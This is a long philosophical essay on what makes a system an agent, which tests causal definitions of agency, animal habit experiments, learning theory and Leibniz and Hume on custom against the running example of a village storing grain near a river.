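The village that never moves its grain resembles the rock. If it would leave its grain on low ground whatever that led to, it isn't doing so to win a river god's blessing or for any other purpose. This holds even though its behaviour is ideal for pleasing such a god, just as any fixed policy is ideal for pleasing some imaginable god. The causal definition therefore rules out pleasing the river god as the village's goal, without appealing to simplicity or to a list of acceptable goals.

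Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the machine on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. By itself, then, the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

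Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as part of the agent in most systems trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the system's policy changes with the effects of its actions. Once training ends, the policy generally stays the same even if those actions begin to have other effects, so they generally don't count the finished policy alone as an agent.

A good reason to include the process is that we can't explain why a thermostat turns the heating on below 19°C instead of above it without mentioning what its designers wanted and what they knew about heaters. By the same reasoning, a spoon and its maker together form an agent, since she would have shaped it differently if soup behaved differently. That seems harmless because the maker was already an agent, but it is less so when the process is natural selection, which Okasha hesitates to treat as an agent.

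A village can end up like the finished policy. Suppose it spent forty years learning about the river, but its customs have since become sacred and nobody may change them. Its history shows that the process behind the customs responded to results, but not that the village would now leave the ridge if the ridge began to flood.

One weakness of the definition is that it requires the system to be aware of the change. Kenton and colleagues note that this is easy to arrange with people, because one can tell them. A mouse needs repeated trials to learn of it. One can't tell a thermostat about the change, so someone defending its agency could always say that it had not yet learned about the cooling machine. To rule out this defense, one has to decide beforehand how much exposure is enough.

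### Moving the flood, or flooding the ridge

Two interventions show what the villagers have learned. In the first, the river starts to rise three weeks earlier than usual. In the second, it rises on the usual date, but a landslip has changed its course, so the water now collects around the sheds on the ridge and the low ground stays dry. Both changes last, and the villagers have time to notice them.

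The first intervention tests whether the village has learned about its environment, and the second whether it has learned about its own actions. Four imaginary cases show that the results can differ:

| System | The river rises three weeks early | The ridge floods and low ground stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Village that always carts to a shrine on the ridge ten days before the river is due | Carts earlier | Still carts to the ridge |
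| Household that carts on a fixed feast day and picks the place with its jar of beans | Keeps the old date | Changes to low ground, very slowly |
| Village whose customs nobody may alter | Keeps the old date | Still carts to the ridge |
| Village that wants dry grain and knows what happened | Carts earlier | Leaves its grain on low ground |

As far as anyone can tell, the slime mould resembles the village with the shrine. The moulds adjusted to each new interval between dry pulses, but nobody tested whether they would stop slowing down if it harmed them. If the oscillator model is right, they wouldn't stop, because nothing in the model detects the effects of slowing down.

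The household with the jar does respond to results, but it can respond very slowly. Suppose four sacks have survived on the ridge in each of the last forty years, so the jar holds 161 white beans for the ridge and one black bean for low ground. If the ridge floods every year from now on, the household will take 162 years on average to draw the black bean for the first time. It will take about 360 years on average before the household is as likely to choose low ground as the ridge.

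Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has settled down, which strictly requires an infinite number of rounds, so they would not count the household's slowness against it. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues from much the same research group, instead treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It suggests measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change.

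They also borrow a distinction from Dennett between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. The household with the jar adapts by experience, so it has to lose grain for generations before it changes. A household that hears about the landslip and works out that the water will now reach the sheds can change its plans that afternoon, before it loses any grain. A household that learns by copying this neighbour does nearly as well.

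### Does the formal criterion separate the two tests?

The short definition does not clearly separate the two interventions. When the river rises early, carting on the old date no longer saves the grain, so in both cases an action has come to influence the world differently. The shrine village adapts to the first change, so it seems to qualify under the definition.

The paper's formal criterion is more exact. Let V be something the system might be deciding, such as where to keep its grain, and let W be something it might care about. V is a decision and W is one of its goals if two conditions hold:

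1. V's mechanism responds to a change in W's mechanism, even after an experimenter has removed all of W's effects on other variables.
2. This response disappears when an experimenter has removed all of V's effects on other variables.

The first condition excludes things that are only a means to a goal. If the mouse got cheese just as often wherever it ended up, it would stop caring how slippery the ice was, so its position is not a goal in itself. The second condition excludes responses that have nothing to do with what V achieves.

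A simple model of the village needs three variables: the week when the river rises, where the villagers keep the grain each week, and how much of it survives. The first two variables affect only the third, and the villagers plan where to keep the grain before they see the river rise. The first intervention changes the mechanism that determines when the river rises. The second changes how the grain's survival depends on the river and the storage.

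In this model, the river's timing can never meet both conditions. The river and the storage affect only the grain, so a single experiment can remove the effects of both. The experimenter seals the grain in watertight barrels, so it survives wherever it is, and then shifts the date of the flood. If the villagers still change their carting date, the second condition fails, and if they don't, the first fails. So no response to the date of the flood, however accurate, can by itself make storage a decision.

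Flooding the ridge can distinguish the two villages. A village that wants dry grain changes its storage when the ridge becomes the wet place. This satisfies the first condition, because the grain has no further effects in the model. The village also satisfies the second condition, because it would have no reason to change its storage if storage made no difference to the grain, whether all of the grain survived or none did. The shrine village keeps going to the ridge and fails the test.

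The formal criterion therefore separates the two kinds of learning better than the slogan does. This matters for the original argument because the evidence that the village learned a regularity is mostly evidence of the first kind of learning. The shrine village and the village that wants dry grain would look much the same over forty years on a river that never changed its course.

### Houses that pass and beans that fail

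The criterion gives odder results for two of the earlier examples. In the stock of 1,000 houses, selection alone raised the share built on posts from 10% to about 68% in five floods. Suppose the posts then begin to rot, so raised houses survive a flood with probability 0.5 and low ones with probability 0.9. After five more floods, the share is back to 10%. If both types survive equally well, the expected share does not change, whatever the survival rate.

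The share of raised houses depends on how a floor affects survival, and stops responding when floors make no difference to survival. Both conditions hold, so the type of floor counts as a decision and survival as its goal. But no house's floor ever changed, and nothing in the stock of houses uses the share.

The jar of beans, however, fails the second condition. Suppose four sacks survive each year wherever the household stores its grain. Whichever colour the household draws early gets more beans, and therefore more draws. In the long run, about six in ten such jars have more than 90% of their beans in one colour. If no grain ever survives, the jar keeps its one white bean and one black. So the household's policy responds to how much grain survives even when its choice of place has no effect on that amount. By the strict criterion the household makes no decision, although it would eventually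 leave a ridge that floods.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies the right decisions and goals, but only under assumptions that rule out such cases. The proof assumes that agents always choose the best policy and don't drift between equally good ones, as the jar does. It also assumes that only decisions can depend on an outcome in the way the two conditions describe. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that without their stronger assumptions, the method may find decisions where there are none. The proof therefore can't settle whether the stock of houses is an agent or has been misidentified as one.

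The method also has trouble counting agents. When a person and a robot helper share a goal, it merges them into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. It would probably also merge households that all want a shared granary to stay dry.

In another of their examples, one part of a learning program predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part takes the action with the best prediction. If actions begin to affect the world differently, the first part changes its predictions, and the second changes its choices only because the predictions have changed. The method finds two agents with different goals, but a coarser model of the same program contains only one. As Abel and colleagues stress, the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

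### Letting the future affect the past

One way to exclude the houses is to require that an agent foresee something. In *Saving Time*, a 2021 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant describes an agent as "a mechanism through which the future is able to affect the past." An agent models what its actions would lead to and chooses on that basis. In a sense, the consequence then causes the action that precedes it, as when the villagers cart their grain in April because doing so will keep it dry in May.

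Kenton and colleagues think their definition closely matches this one. The mouse's choice affects the cheese it gets, while the arrow between the mechanisms runs the other way, from the cheese to the policy.

An obvious reply is that later effects can't influence earlier actions, even in a feedback loop. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is now colder than the setting. If somebody leaves a window open in January, the room never gets warm, but the thermostat still turns on the heating, just as it would have with the window shut.

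The reply also applies to people who plan. If a landslip will hold back the river this year but the villagers don't know it, they will cart their grain away anyway. If they hear a false rumour of a landslip, they may leave the grain where it is, although the flood is on its way. They act on what they expect, which they work out from past floods and present news.

Garrabrant's essay already contains most of the answer. He suggests that an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, which comes before the physical consequences. On that reading, the cause of the choice is a forecast, and "time travel" is a vivid way of saying that good forecasts make present actions fit later events. He adds that standard causal models handle this badly because, when one variable is a rough version of another, they draw the arrow from the detailed version to the rough one. He needs the arrow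 to run the other way, so that a rough idea of next month's flood comes before the flood itself.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's policy does not require influence from the future either, because a mechanism is a lasting fact about how things respond, not a later event. The villagers could learn that the ridge keeps grain dry because it had done so in earlier years.

If an agent needs a model of what its actions lead to, then the houses and the thermostat are not agents, and neither is the jar of beans by itself. The disadvantage is that someone has to look inside a system, or at least infer what is there, whereas the causal definition needed only experiments on its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues announce a result that a system must have a causal model in order to adapt, which would lessen this disadvantage. The result presumably concerns faster and more general adaptation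 than that of the houses, which respond to new survival rates without a model of anything.

### What counts as a policy

Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in a comment on the online summary of *Discovering Agents*. To test whether a policy adapts, one must first decide what counts as a policy and what inside the system counts as representing its influence on the world. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from something that represents a desire to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. He thinks the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it offers a way to identify them.

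Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He concludes that it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. This extends the definition consistently, but anyone who objects to calling the stock of houses an agent will also object to this conclusion.

His other reply is that repetition can show where the policy is. In the village, this year's plan for storing grain depends on where the grain was last year and how much of it survived. If the model leaves out last year's events and treats the plan as the same variable in both years, an arrow runs from the way storage affects grain to the plan itself. The paper does this for a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines.

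The modeller can treat each yearly flood as a round, but still has to choose what to record in it. If the river starts to rise early, someone who records only dates will think that the village that carts when the water turns brown has a new policy, but someone who also records the water's colour will not. When the ridge floods, both will agree that the village has not adapted, because it still carts to the ridge. The result of this second intervention depends less on what the modeller records, which is another reason to prefer it.

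It isn't completely immune. A village that follows the rule "Store the grain wherever less of it rotted in the last ten years" keeps the same rule even when it abandons the ridge. Carey is right that somebody has to draw a line between applying a policy and changing it, but where the line falls may not matter much here. Under either description, the village moves its grain because the ridge stopped protecting it, which the shrine village cannot do.

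The same distinction is disputed for language models whose internal parameters stay fixed during use. By the rule for finished policies, such a model, considered apart from its training, would generally not be an agent. Yet if a user tells it that a command which used to delete files now only archives them, it may use the command differently for the rest of the conversation. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the causal definition and count this as contextual adaptation, a weaker kind than changing one's parameters, while they credit a thermostat with no adaptation at all. They also require an agent to represent how actions relate to outcomes, and they rate language models low on this because, in their view, the models have learned only correlations between prompts and responses. The model's policy has adapted if "policy" means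 how it handles the command at a given point in the conversation, but not if it means the fixed rule that maps whole conversations to replies. Even in the first sense, the change ends with the conversation unless something outside the model stores it.

Everitt hopes to define "proper agents", whose agency is their own and not just inherited from whatever made them. He thinks a human would qualify, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not quite. By that standard, a village has a much better claim to being a proper agent if its living members would move their grain off a flooded ridge than if it would have to die out and be replaced by settlers with other customs.

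## Habit and goal-directed action

A villager hears that the ridge will flood this year, so she leaves her grain on low ground. She believes that carting the grain uphill would get it wet, and she wants it dry. Neither the belief nor the desire alone would change her plans. Psychologists who study animals have based a definition of purposeful behaviour on this combination. A rat can't report what it believes or wants, so they have had to find experiments that reveal both.

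Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out two criteria for goal-directed action in a 1990 paper, *The Intentionality of Animal Action*. The animal must act because it believes that the action causes a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and because it wants that outcome now (the desire criterion). A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers because it was rewarded there before, whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. Dickinson's later definition of goal-directed action, which *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes, adds that the belief and desire must interact "in a way that rationalizes the action", so a rat that has both but presses a lever out of routine would not meet it.

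### Rats that go off their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Later, with no lever available, the experimenters let the rats eat and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Some rats became ill after eating the food they had earned by pressing, and the others after eating the free food. Each group came to avoid the food that had preceded its illness. The experimenters then gave the rats the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats that avoided the earned food pressed less than those that avoided the free food.

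Both groups had been ill, so feeling unwell doesn't explain the difference. The absence of food during the test is just as important. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats might have pressed less simply because each press brought something they now disliked. An animal with no idea of what the lever does could learn that much. But these rats had never pressed the lever and received a food that disgusted them. They had learned in one phase that pressing brings the food and in another that the food is bad, and they had to combine the two. Both groups also learned during the test that the lever had stopped working, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

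The rats may still have avoided the lever merely because it reminded them of the bad food. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on the theory behind these experiments, therefore treats a change in the outcome's value as a test of desire only, and also requires that the effect depend on the causal link between action and outcome. Experiments with several actions help here. When thirsty rats have learned different actions for differently flavoured drinks, making one flavour unpleasant reduces the action that produced it more than the others, which a general dislike of the cage would not explain.

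A rat may also fail the test without acting from habit. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) describe rats that went from hungry to thirsty. This changed what the rats would do for sugar water, but only if they had already had the chance to consume both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Similarly, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that rats kept pressing for pellets after becoming less hungry, unless they had eaten those pellets in that state before. Apparently the rats had to learn what the food was worth to them in their new state.

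This does not seem to hold for every kind of wanting. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts the finding with an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, whose rats knew a lever only as the signal for a disgustingly salty squirt of water. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt for the first time, they went eagerly to the lever before tasting salt in that state.

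### Does the animal know what its action does?

To test the belief criterion, an experimenter can leave the reward as attractive as ever and change whether the action produces it. The usual measure of the link is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a lever press has a 5% chance of bringing water in any second, and water never comes without a press. ΔP, the difference between the probabilities of water with and without a press, is 0.05. If the experimenter also gives water in 5% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero, although a press is still as likely to bring water as before. Lynn Hammond used schedules of this kind with thirsty rats in 1980, and the rats pressed much less once water came just as often without pressing.

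A rule that strengthened whatever came before a reward would not obviously predict this drop in pressing, because presses still came before water. But free water also rewards whatever else the rat is doing, such as waiting by the spout, and that behavior could replace pressing even if the rat had no beliefs about causes. Hammond's result fits the belief criterion but does not quite prove that rats meet it.

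Some animals do much worse. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, four days old when training began, in a narrow alley with a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could catch it by walking further than usual. For the other half, it moved twice as far, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. If a chick in this second group started 7.6 cm from the cup and walked 7.6 cm towards it, the chick would end up 15.2 cm from it. If the chick walked 7.6 cm the other way, the cup would reach it.

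Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. In some groups everything the chick could see moved along with the cup, and in others only the cup moved.

| What moved | Success when the cup moved half as far | Success when the cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | 94% | 22% |
| Only the cup | 99% | 35% |

The chicks in the last column reached the cup in at least 96% of trials when the machinery was switched off, so they were not weak or slow. Most of the chicks for which only the cup moved even learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked the meeting place, but then they got worse again. They began to turn towards the food too early and chased it away. One chick in the harder condition failed only 6 of its last 60 trials by sidestepping along the alley with its head up, apparently ignoring the cup until it was level with the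 tape.

Hershberger concluded that a chick can choose what to approach but not the movements that bring it closer, which follow automatically from what it sees. In everyday terms the chick has a goal, but it seems to lack a belief that could override the automatic response, one about how walking affects its distance from the food.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that chicks which still get food in about 30% of trials may succeed often enough to keep believing that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal that predicted food. Under a new rule, pecking cancelled the food. The signal then stopped predicting food and the pigeon stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Food obtained by not pecking had revived the pecking, so a belief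 that pecking brings food can hardly explain it. This answer is convincing for the pigeon but less so for the chicks, which did not go through such regular cycles.

Heyes and Dickinson also explain why doing well is poor evidence of purpose. Evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings, so behaviour that isn't based on beliefs will still look rational there. To tell whether an animal is acting on beliefs, one has to observe it where its actions have unusual effects.

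### How practice turns an action into a habit

In 1982 Christopher Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. When he paired the food with illness, the rats with 100 presses pressed less in the test. The rats with 500 no longer wanted the food either, but they kept pressing about as much as rats whose food had not been paired with illness.

*Actions and Habits* describes the two kinds of control as systems whose effects add up. In its model, the goal-directed system learns what an action does from the correlation between how often the animal acts and how often the outcome comes. This may help explain the effect of practice. A rat that has settled into pressing at a steady rate has few slow periods to compare with fast ones, so it has little evidence that pressing makes a difference.

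The reliability of the reward also seems to matter. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned two signals, each with its own lever. For the last three sessions, the experimenters rewarded presses in only half of one signal's presentations, and the rats' responses to that signal came under goal-directed control. An animal apparently has less reason to keep track of what its action brings when the cue always predicts the same result.

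This result slightly complicates the village example, because a river that floods every year creates ideal conditions for forming habits. After forty years of carting the grain, the villagers also have no recent year in which they left it where it was, so they can't calculate ΔP from their own experience, however certain they are that carting works.

### People are harder to overtrain

Psychologists have struggled to repeat Adams's result with people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally, although many studies had induced them in rats by overtraining alone. An earlier study by Tricomi and colleagues had seemed to succeed. Participants worked for snacks, ate one of them until they no longer wanted it, and could then work for it again. Those with more training kept responding for that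 snack.

Later attempts to replicate this found that the amount of training made no difference. Two of the research groups suggested that most people's habits had already reached full strength after very little training. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) proposes instead that the snacks had not really lost their value. Experimenters can't make people eat what they earn, and participants may be embarrassed to overeat or unsure what the task is for. Someone who keeps pressing because she still wants the crisps a bit, or because she thinks the experimenter wants her to, isn't acting from habit. The study replaced food with money to avoid these problems and again found no effect of longer training. This doesn't rule out the possibility that habits reach full strength early, but it makes the apparent habits in the snack experiments harder to trust.

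Tests that change an action's effect have not been much better at detecting habits in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) gave people long training in which responding made a reward more likely, then reversed the relation so that responding made the reward less likely. The test did not reveal the inflexibility its designers expected.

More natural settings have been more successful. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on participants' phones, and longer training did make people less sensitive to a loss of value. Oddly, the more engaged players, who had practised more and earned more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a task that induces inflexible responses within about an hour. However, the researchers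 had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another, and have not yet compared the task with other measures of habit.

People do sometimes act from habit, as when someone drives to their old office on the first day of a new job. But the human experiments give us reason to doubt that enough repetition reliably produces a habit. We therefore can't conclude that the villagers act from habit just because they have carted their grain forty times.

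### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Computer scientists have a related distinction between two ways of choosing actions. A model-free learner stores a value for each action. After each result it corrects that value by a fixed share of the error, as the carpenter did with his flood forecasts. The stored number contains no information about what the reward consisted of. A model-based learner instead predicts the outcomes of each action and adds up what they are worth to it now:

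value of action = Σ P(outcome | action) × present worth of outcome

Suppose the rat's food is worth 1 at first and −1 after the illness, and a model-free learner corrects 10% of each prediction error. A model-based rat that is sure the lever brings food values pressing at −1 before it presses again, while a model-free rat still values it at 1. If the test delivers no food, seven presses reduce the model-free rat's value to 0.48, whether or not illness has devalued the food. If the test delivers the devalued food, the value falls below zero after the seventh press, so within a minute or so the model-free rat would look as if it had been model-based all along.

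Prediction can take a lot of computation. A household that chooses among three storage places each year must consider 59,049 plans if it wants to compare all of them for the next ten years, while a model-free household has only three numbers to compare.

The phone experiment gives a reason to doubt that model-free learning is the same as habit and model-based learning the same as goal-directed action. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. The computational distinction still helps explain why the rat experiments work, but a person's score on one test may not predict their score on the other.

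### When silt becomes worth money

The rat experiment has a fairly close equivalent in the village. Every spring the villagers close a gap in the bank beside their barley field with brushwood and clay so that the flood doesn't cover the field with silt. One winter a pedlar tells the villagers, none of whom has ever sold silt, that a brickmaker has started paying more for it than the barley is worth.

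If they leave the gap open that first spring, that would be good evidence of goal-directed action, because they have combined something they knew about the gap with something they have just learned about silt. If they close it as usual, and change only after the bank breaks one year and the silt brings in money, a model-free rule would explain their behaviour equally well, so the second spring after a profitable flood is a very weak test.

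Flooding the ridge changed the effect of the villagers' action. Here the gap has the same effect as before, but that effect is no longer valuable. A household that picks beans from a jar might eventually leave a flooded ridge, but it could not respond to the pedlar's news, because beans are added to the jar only in response to results.

The test also needs a control like the rats that fell ill after the free food. A second village could hear that the brickmaker wants reeds, which grow equally well with the gap open or closed. If that village also stops closing the gap, the news has probably just disrupted its routine.

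Closing the gap in the first spring would not prove that the villagers act from habit. They may distrust the pedlar, or they may be unable to agree on who would get the money. They may also need to sell some silt before its value changes for them, just as the rats had to taste the food in their new condition. An experimenter could check this last possibility by buying a few baskets of silt from the river's edge, so that the villagers learn what silt is worth to them without learning anything new about the gap.

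### Is a good habit rational?

If the villagers do close the gap from habit, there is a simple argument that they are not acting rationally. On this view, a person acts rationally when she does something because it serves something she wants. She would act from habit even if the outcome had become worthless to her, so even when a habit does serve something she wants, that cannot be why she acts on it now. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes a standard philosophical distinction of this kind. Associations are enough to explain a mere response, but explaining a genuinely purposive action requires showing what made it sensible from the agent's point of view.

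The usual reply is that thinking costs time and effort, so relying on habits can be the sensible choice. This is often true, and we can put rough numbers on it. Let a meeting about the gap cost the village 2% of a harvest. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a permanent change that makes the old practice cost half a harvest a year, until the next meeting puts it right. Ignoring the small chance of two changes between meetings, the average yearly costs are:

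| Villagers reconsider | Cost of meetings | Loss from an outdated practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Every third year | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Every tenth year | 0.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

So the villagers do better with a habit they review every third year than by deciding afresh each spring. If they never review the habit, they lose heavily in the long run, with an expected loss of about 20% of a harvest in the fiftieth year alone.

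The reply therefore supports having a habit more than it supports each habitual act. It is strongest when somebody chose the habit or would notice if it stopped being useful. If the practice spread because neighbours copied one another, and no one would notice, it can still meet the success standard, but it was not "well chosen". Whether an unreflective habit can still rest on a reason depends on what responding to a reason requires.

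### Competence at many goals

A habit of closing the gap keeps silt off the field, so it doesn't help when the goal is to collect silt. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any system that does well at a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody designed it to build a model. They accept that deliberate planning is not always necessary or even desirable.

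They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state of the environment, will lead to each possible next state. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that these probabilities never change, and that every state can eventually lead to every other. The agent sees the complete state and never acts at random. Its policy determines the next action from a goal and the history so far.

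A goal may consist of several steps in order, or of alternatives, any of which will do. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest alternative. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, so an agent with δ = 0.1 is at least 90% as successful as anything could be. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate that one can recover from the agent's policy, then

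|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and a depth of n = 101, the estimate is off by at most 4.5 percentage points. At n = 1,001, the maximum error is 1.4 points. For very rare events, though, even a small absolute error can be large compared with their probability.

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Imagine that a sluice opens with probability 0.7 whenever villagers pull its rope. They must pull it twenty times, and before they start they must raise either a red or a blue flag. They succeed with red if the sluice opens at most r times, and with blue if it opens more than r times. When r is 13, blue is the better choice, with a 61% chance of success. When r is 14, red is better, with 58%. Perfectly competent villagers therefore switch from blue to red when r rises from 13 to 14. An observer can infer from this switch that the sluice opens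 about 70% of the time, without the villagers having to state a probability or even think of one.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The error fell as the agent became competent at deeper goals, roughly in line with the formula. It fell even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption.

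*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half. A village that tosses a coin to choose a flag succeeds half the time whatever the sluice does. This is always at least half as good as the best choice, but the village's behaviour reveals nothing about the sluice. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a smaller set of goals, each with only two alternatives, is enough.

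Neither version applies to a village that has learned a single regularity. The observer learned about the sluice from the way the villagers' choice changed with their goal. A village that always carts its grain uphill in April could have many different beliefs about the river, or none. Richens and colleagues make the point more strongly with a second theorem, which shows that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach in the next step even if an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its policy. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, and it need not know how likely that is.

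The good regulator theorem of 1970 doesn't show that the village must model the river to succeed. People often summarise the theorem as the claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, but Richens and colleagues point out that it only establishes, under strong assumptions, that the best controller follows a deterministic policy. That policy could be to do the same thing in every state, and a village could cart uphill whatever happens without modelling the river.

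The new theorem also avoids the river god problem, in which any fixed policy is ideal for some imaginary environment. It recovers the probabilities of the real environment because it assumes that the agent achieves its goals there. That is a strong assumption for a village. A riverbed that keeps rising violates the requirement that probabilities stay constant, and a flood that could permanently destroy the village violates the requirement that every state can lead to every other.

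A system that meets all the conditions might still not be goal-directed in Dickinson's sense. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous book listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the conditions, but someone could follow it without planning, by looking up each action.

Adapting to a new goal also requires different knowledge from adapting to a changed environment. The brickmaker gives the villagers a new goal, and the landslip that floods the ridge changes the river while their goal stays the same. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. Villagers pursuing a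 new goal on the same river may only need to know that muddy water and high water arrive together. If the river changes, they may also need to know whether one causes the other.

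## Responding to reasons

Villagers who know that melting snow causes the flood can work out that a cold spring will delay it, but those who know only that the river has always risen in the same few weeks can't. Leibniz thought this kind of difference separates reason from mere expectation. Hume, writing a generation later, thought both groups depend on the same habit of mind. If he was right, it is harder to say what the reasons standard requires, because past floods may lead us to expect another without our having any argument for it.

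### The dog, the empiric and the astronomer

In *Monadology*, a summary of his philosophy that he began in 1714, Leibniz grants that memory lets animals do something that resembles reasoning. A dog that sees a stick remembers the pain it has caused, howls and runs away. The dog connects the two because they came together before, and one strong impression can have the same effect as many ordinary ones. Leibniz thinks people are usually no different. He compares them to physicians who have a practice but no theory, and writes that "in three-quarters of our actions we are nothing but empirics." Anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has is an empiric in this sense, and only the astronomer judges the matter by reason.

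By this comparison, villagers who cart their grain uphill because the river has always risen in May are empirics, even if they always move it on time. One terrible flood might have taught them as much as forty ordinary ones.

Leibniz describes a practical problem with knowing a pattern but not its cause in the preface to his *New Essays on Human Understanding*. The Greeks and Romans always found that day and night alternated within twenty-four hours, but the pattern fails near the North Pole. People who know only the pattern can't tell whether its cause is still present in a new place. Wise people therefore look for the cause, so that they know when to expect exceptions.

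But Leibniz also sets a much higher standard. He thinks people differ from animals in knowing necessary truths, such as those of mathematics. Knowing about the snow would not meet this standard, because the villagers learned from experience that snow melts in warm weather. The astronomer's prediction isn't a necessary truth either, since Leibniz accepts that the sun may one day cease to exist. The astronomer has calculations that the empiric lacks, but they rely partly on past observation.

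### Hume's answer

Hume's account of expectation works as a reply to Leibniz, whether or not he meant it as one. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asks what makes us expect a new case to resemble past ones. If reason did, it would rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. No proof can establish this principle, because we can imagine nature changing its course without contradicting ourselves. An argument from experience can't establish it either, because nature's past regularity is evidence about the future only if the future resembles the past, which is the point in dispute. Hume concludes that repetition has joined two ideas in our minds, so that we pass from one to the other without argument.

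In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, part of his later *Enquiry*, Hume calls this principle custom and adds another argument for it. We can reach the same conclusions by studying one circle as by studying every circle in the universe. Yet we draw a conclusion from a thousand similar events that we would not draw from one. He thinks the repetition would make no difference if reason were responsible for that conclusion.

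This second argument seems weaker. Laplace's rule is a form of reasoning, and it assigns a higher probability to another flood after ten floods than after one. Hume could still ask why the villagers are entitled to the assumptions behind the rule, so the rule does not answer his main argument.

Custom also works without anyone noticing. *Of knowledge*, a part of the *Treatise*, describes a traveller who stops at the bank of a river. He knows from experience what would happen if he walked on, but he doesn't recall anyone who drowned. Hume also explains why a single careful observation is sometimes enough. We have so often seen similar things behave similarly that expecting them to do so has itself become a habit, which we apply to the new case.

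In *Of the reason of animals*, Hume argues that any explanation of a mental operation that people and animals share must fit both. A dog hears anger in its master's voice and expects a beating. If beatings start to follow a different sign, the dog's expectations change too. The dog has no argument for the uniformity of nature, so custom must explain its expectations, and Hume infers that the same holds for people. He grants that animals have reason, but only because he thinks reason itself is "nothing but a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls". In the *Enquiry*'s version, he adds that argument doesn't guide children, most adults or even philosophers in their daily lives when they make these inferences.

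On this view, the villagers who know about the snow have no firmer foundation than their neighbours, because they too rely on custom when they expect warmth to melt snow and water to run downhill. Hume can still say that they reason better. In a long note, he lists what makes some people better at reasoning, including closer observation, longer chains of consequences, skill at separating the circumstance that matters from those that don't, freedom from prejudice, and access to books and conversation. A village that has separated the melting snow from the feast that falls in the same week reasons well by these standards.

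Hume and Leibniz disagree less about the village than they first appear to. Hume seems right that knowledge of a cause still depends on past experience, and Leibniz seems right that this knowledge helps people anticipate exceptions. If responding to a reason required proof that the future will resemble the past, nobody would ever do it. So an account of reasons has to distinguish in some other way between a belief that rests on evidence and one that past events merely produced.

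### Learning what a sign means

Fred Dretske found the difference in the history of the system. His book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) contains an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. Some states inside an animal indicate things outside it, because they occur only when those things are present.
2. In learning, such a state can come to cause a movement because of what it indicates, since the movement pays off only when that thing is there.
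3. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating that thing. It now represents it, and can misrepresent it.
4. What the state represents then helps to explain the behaviour, so the animal acts for a reason.

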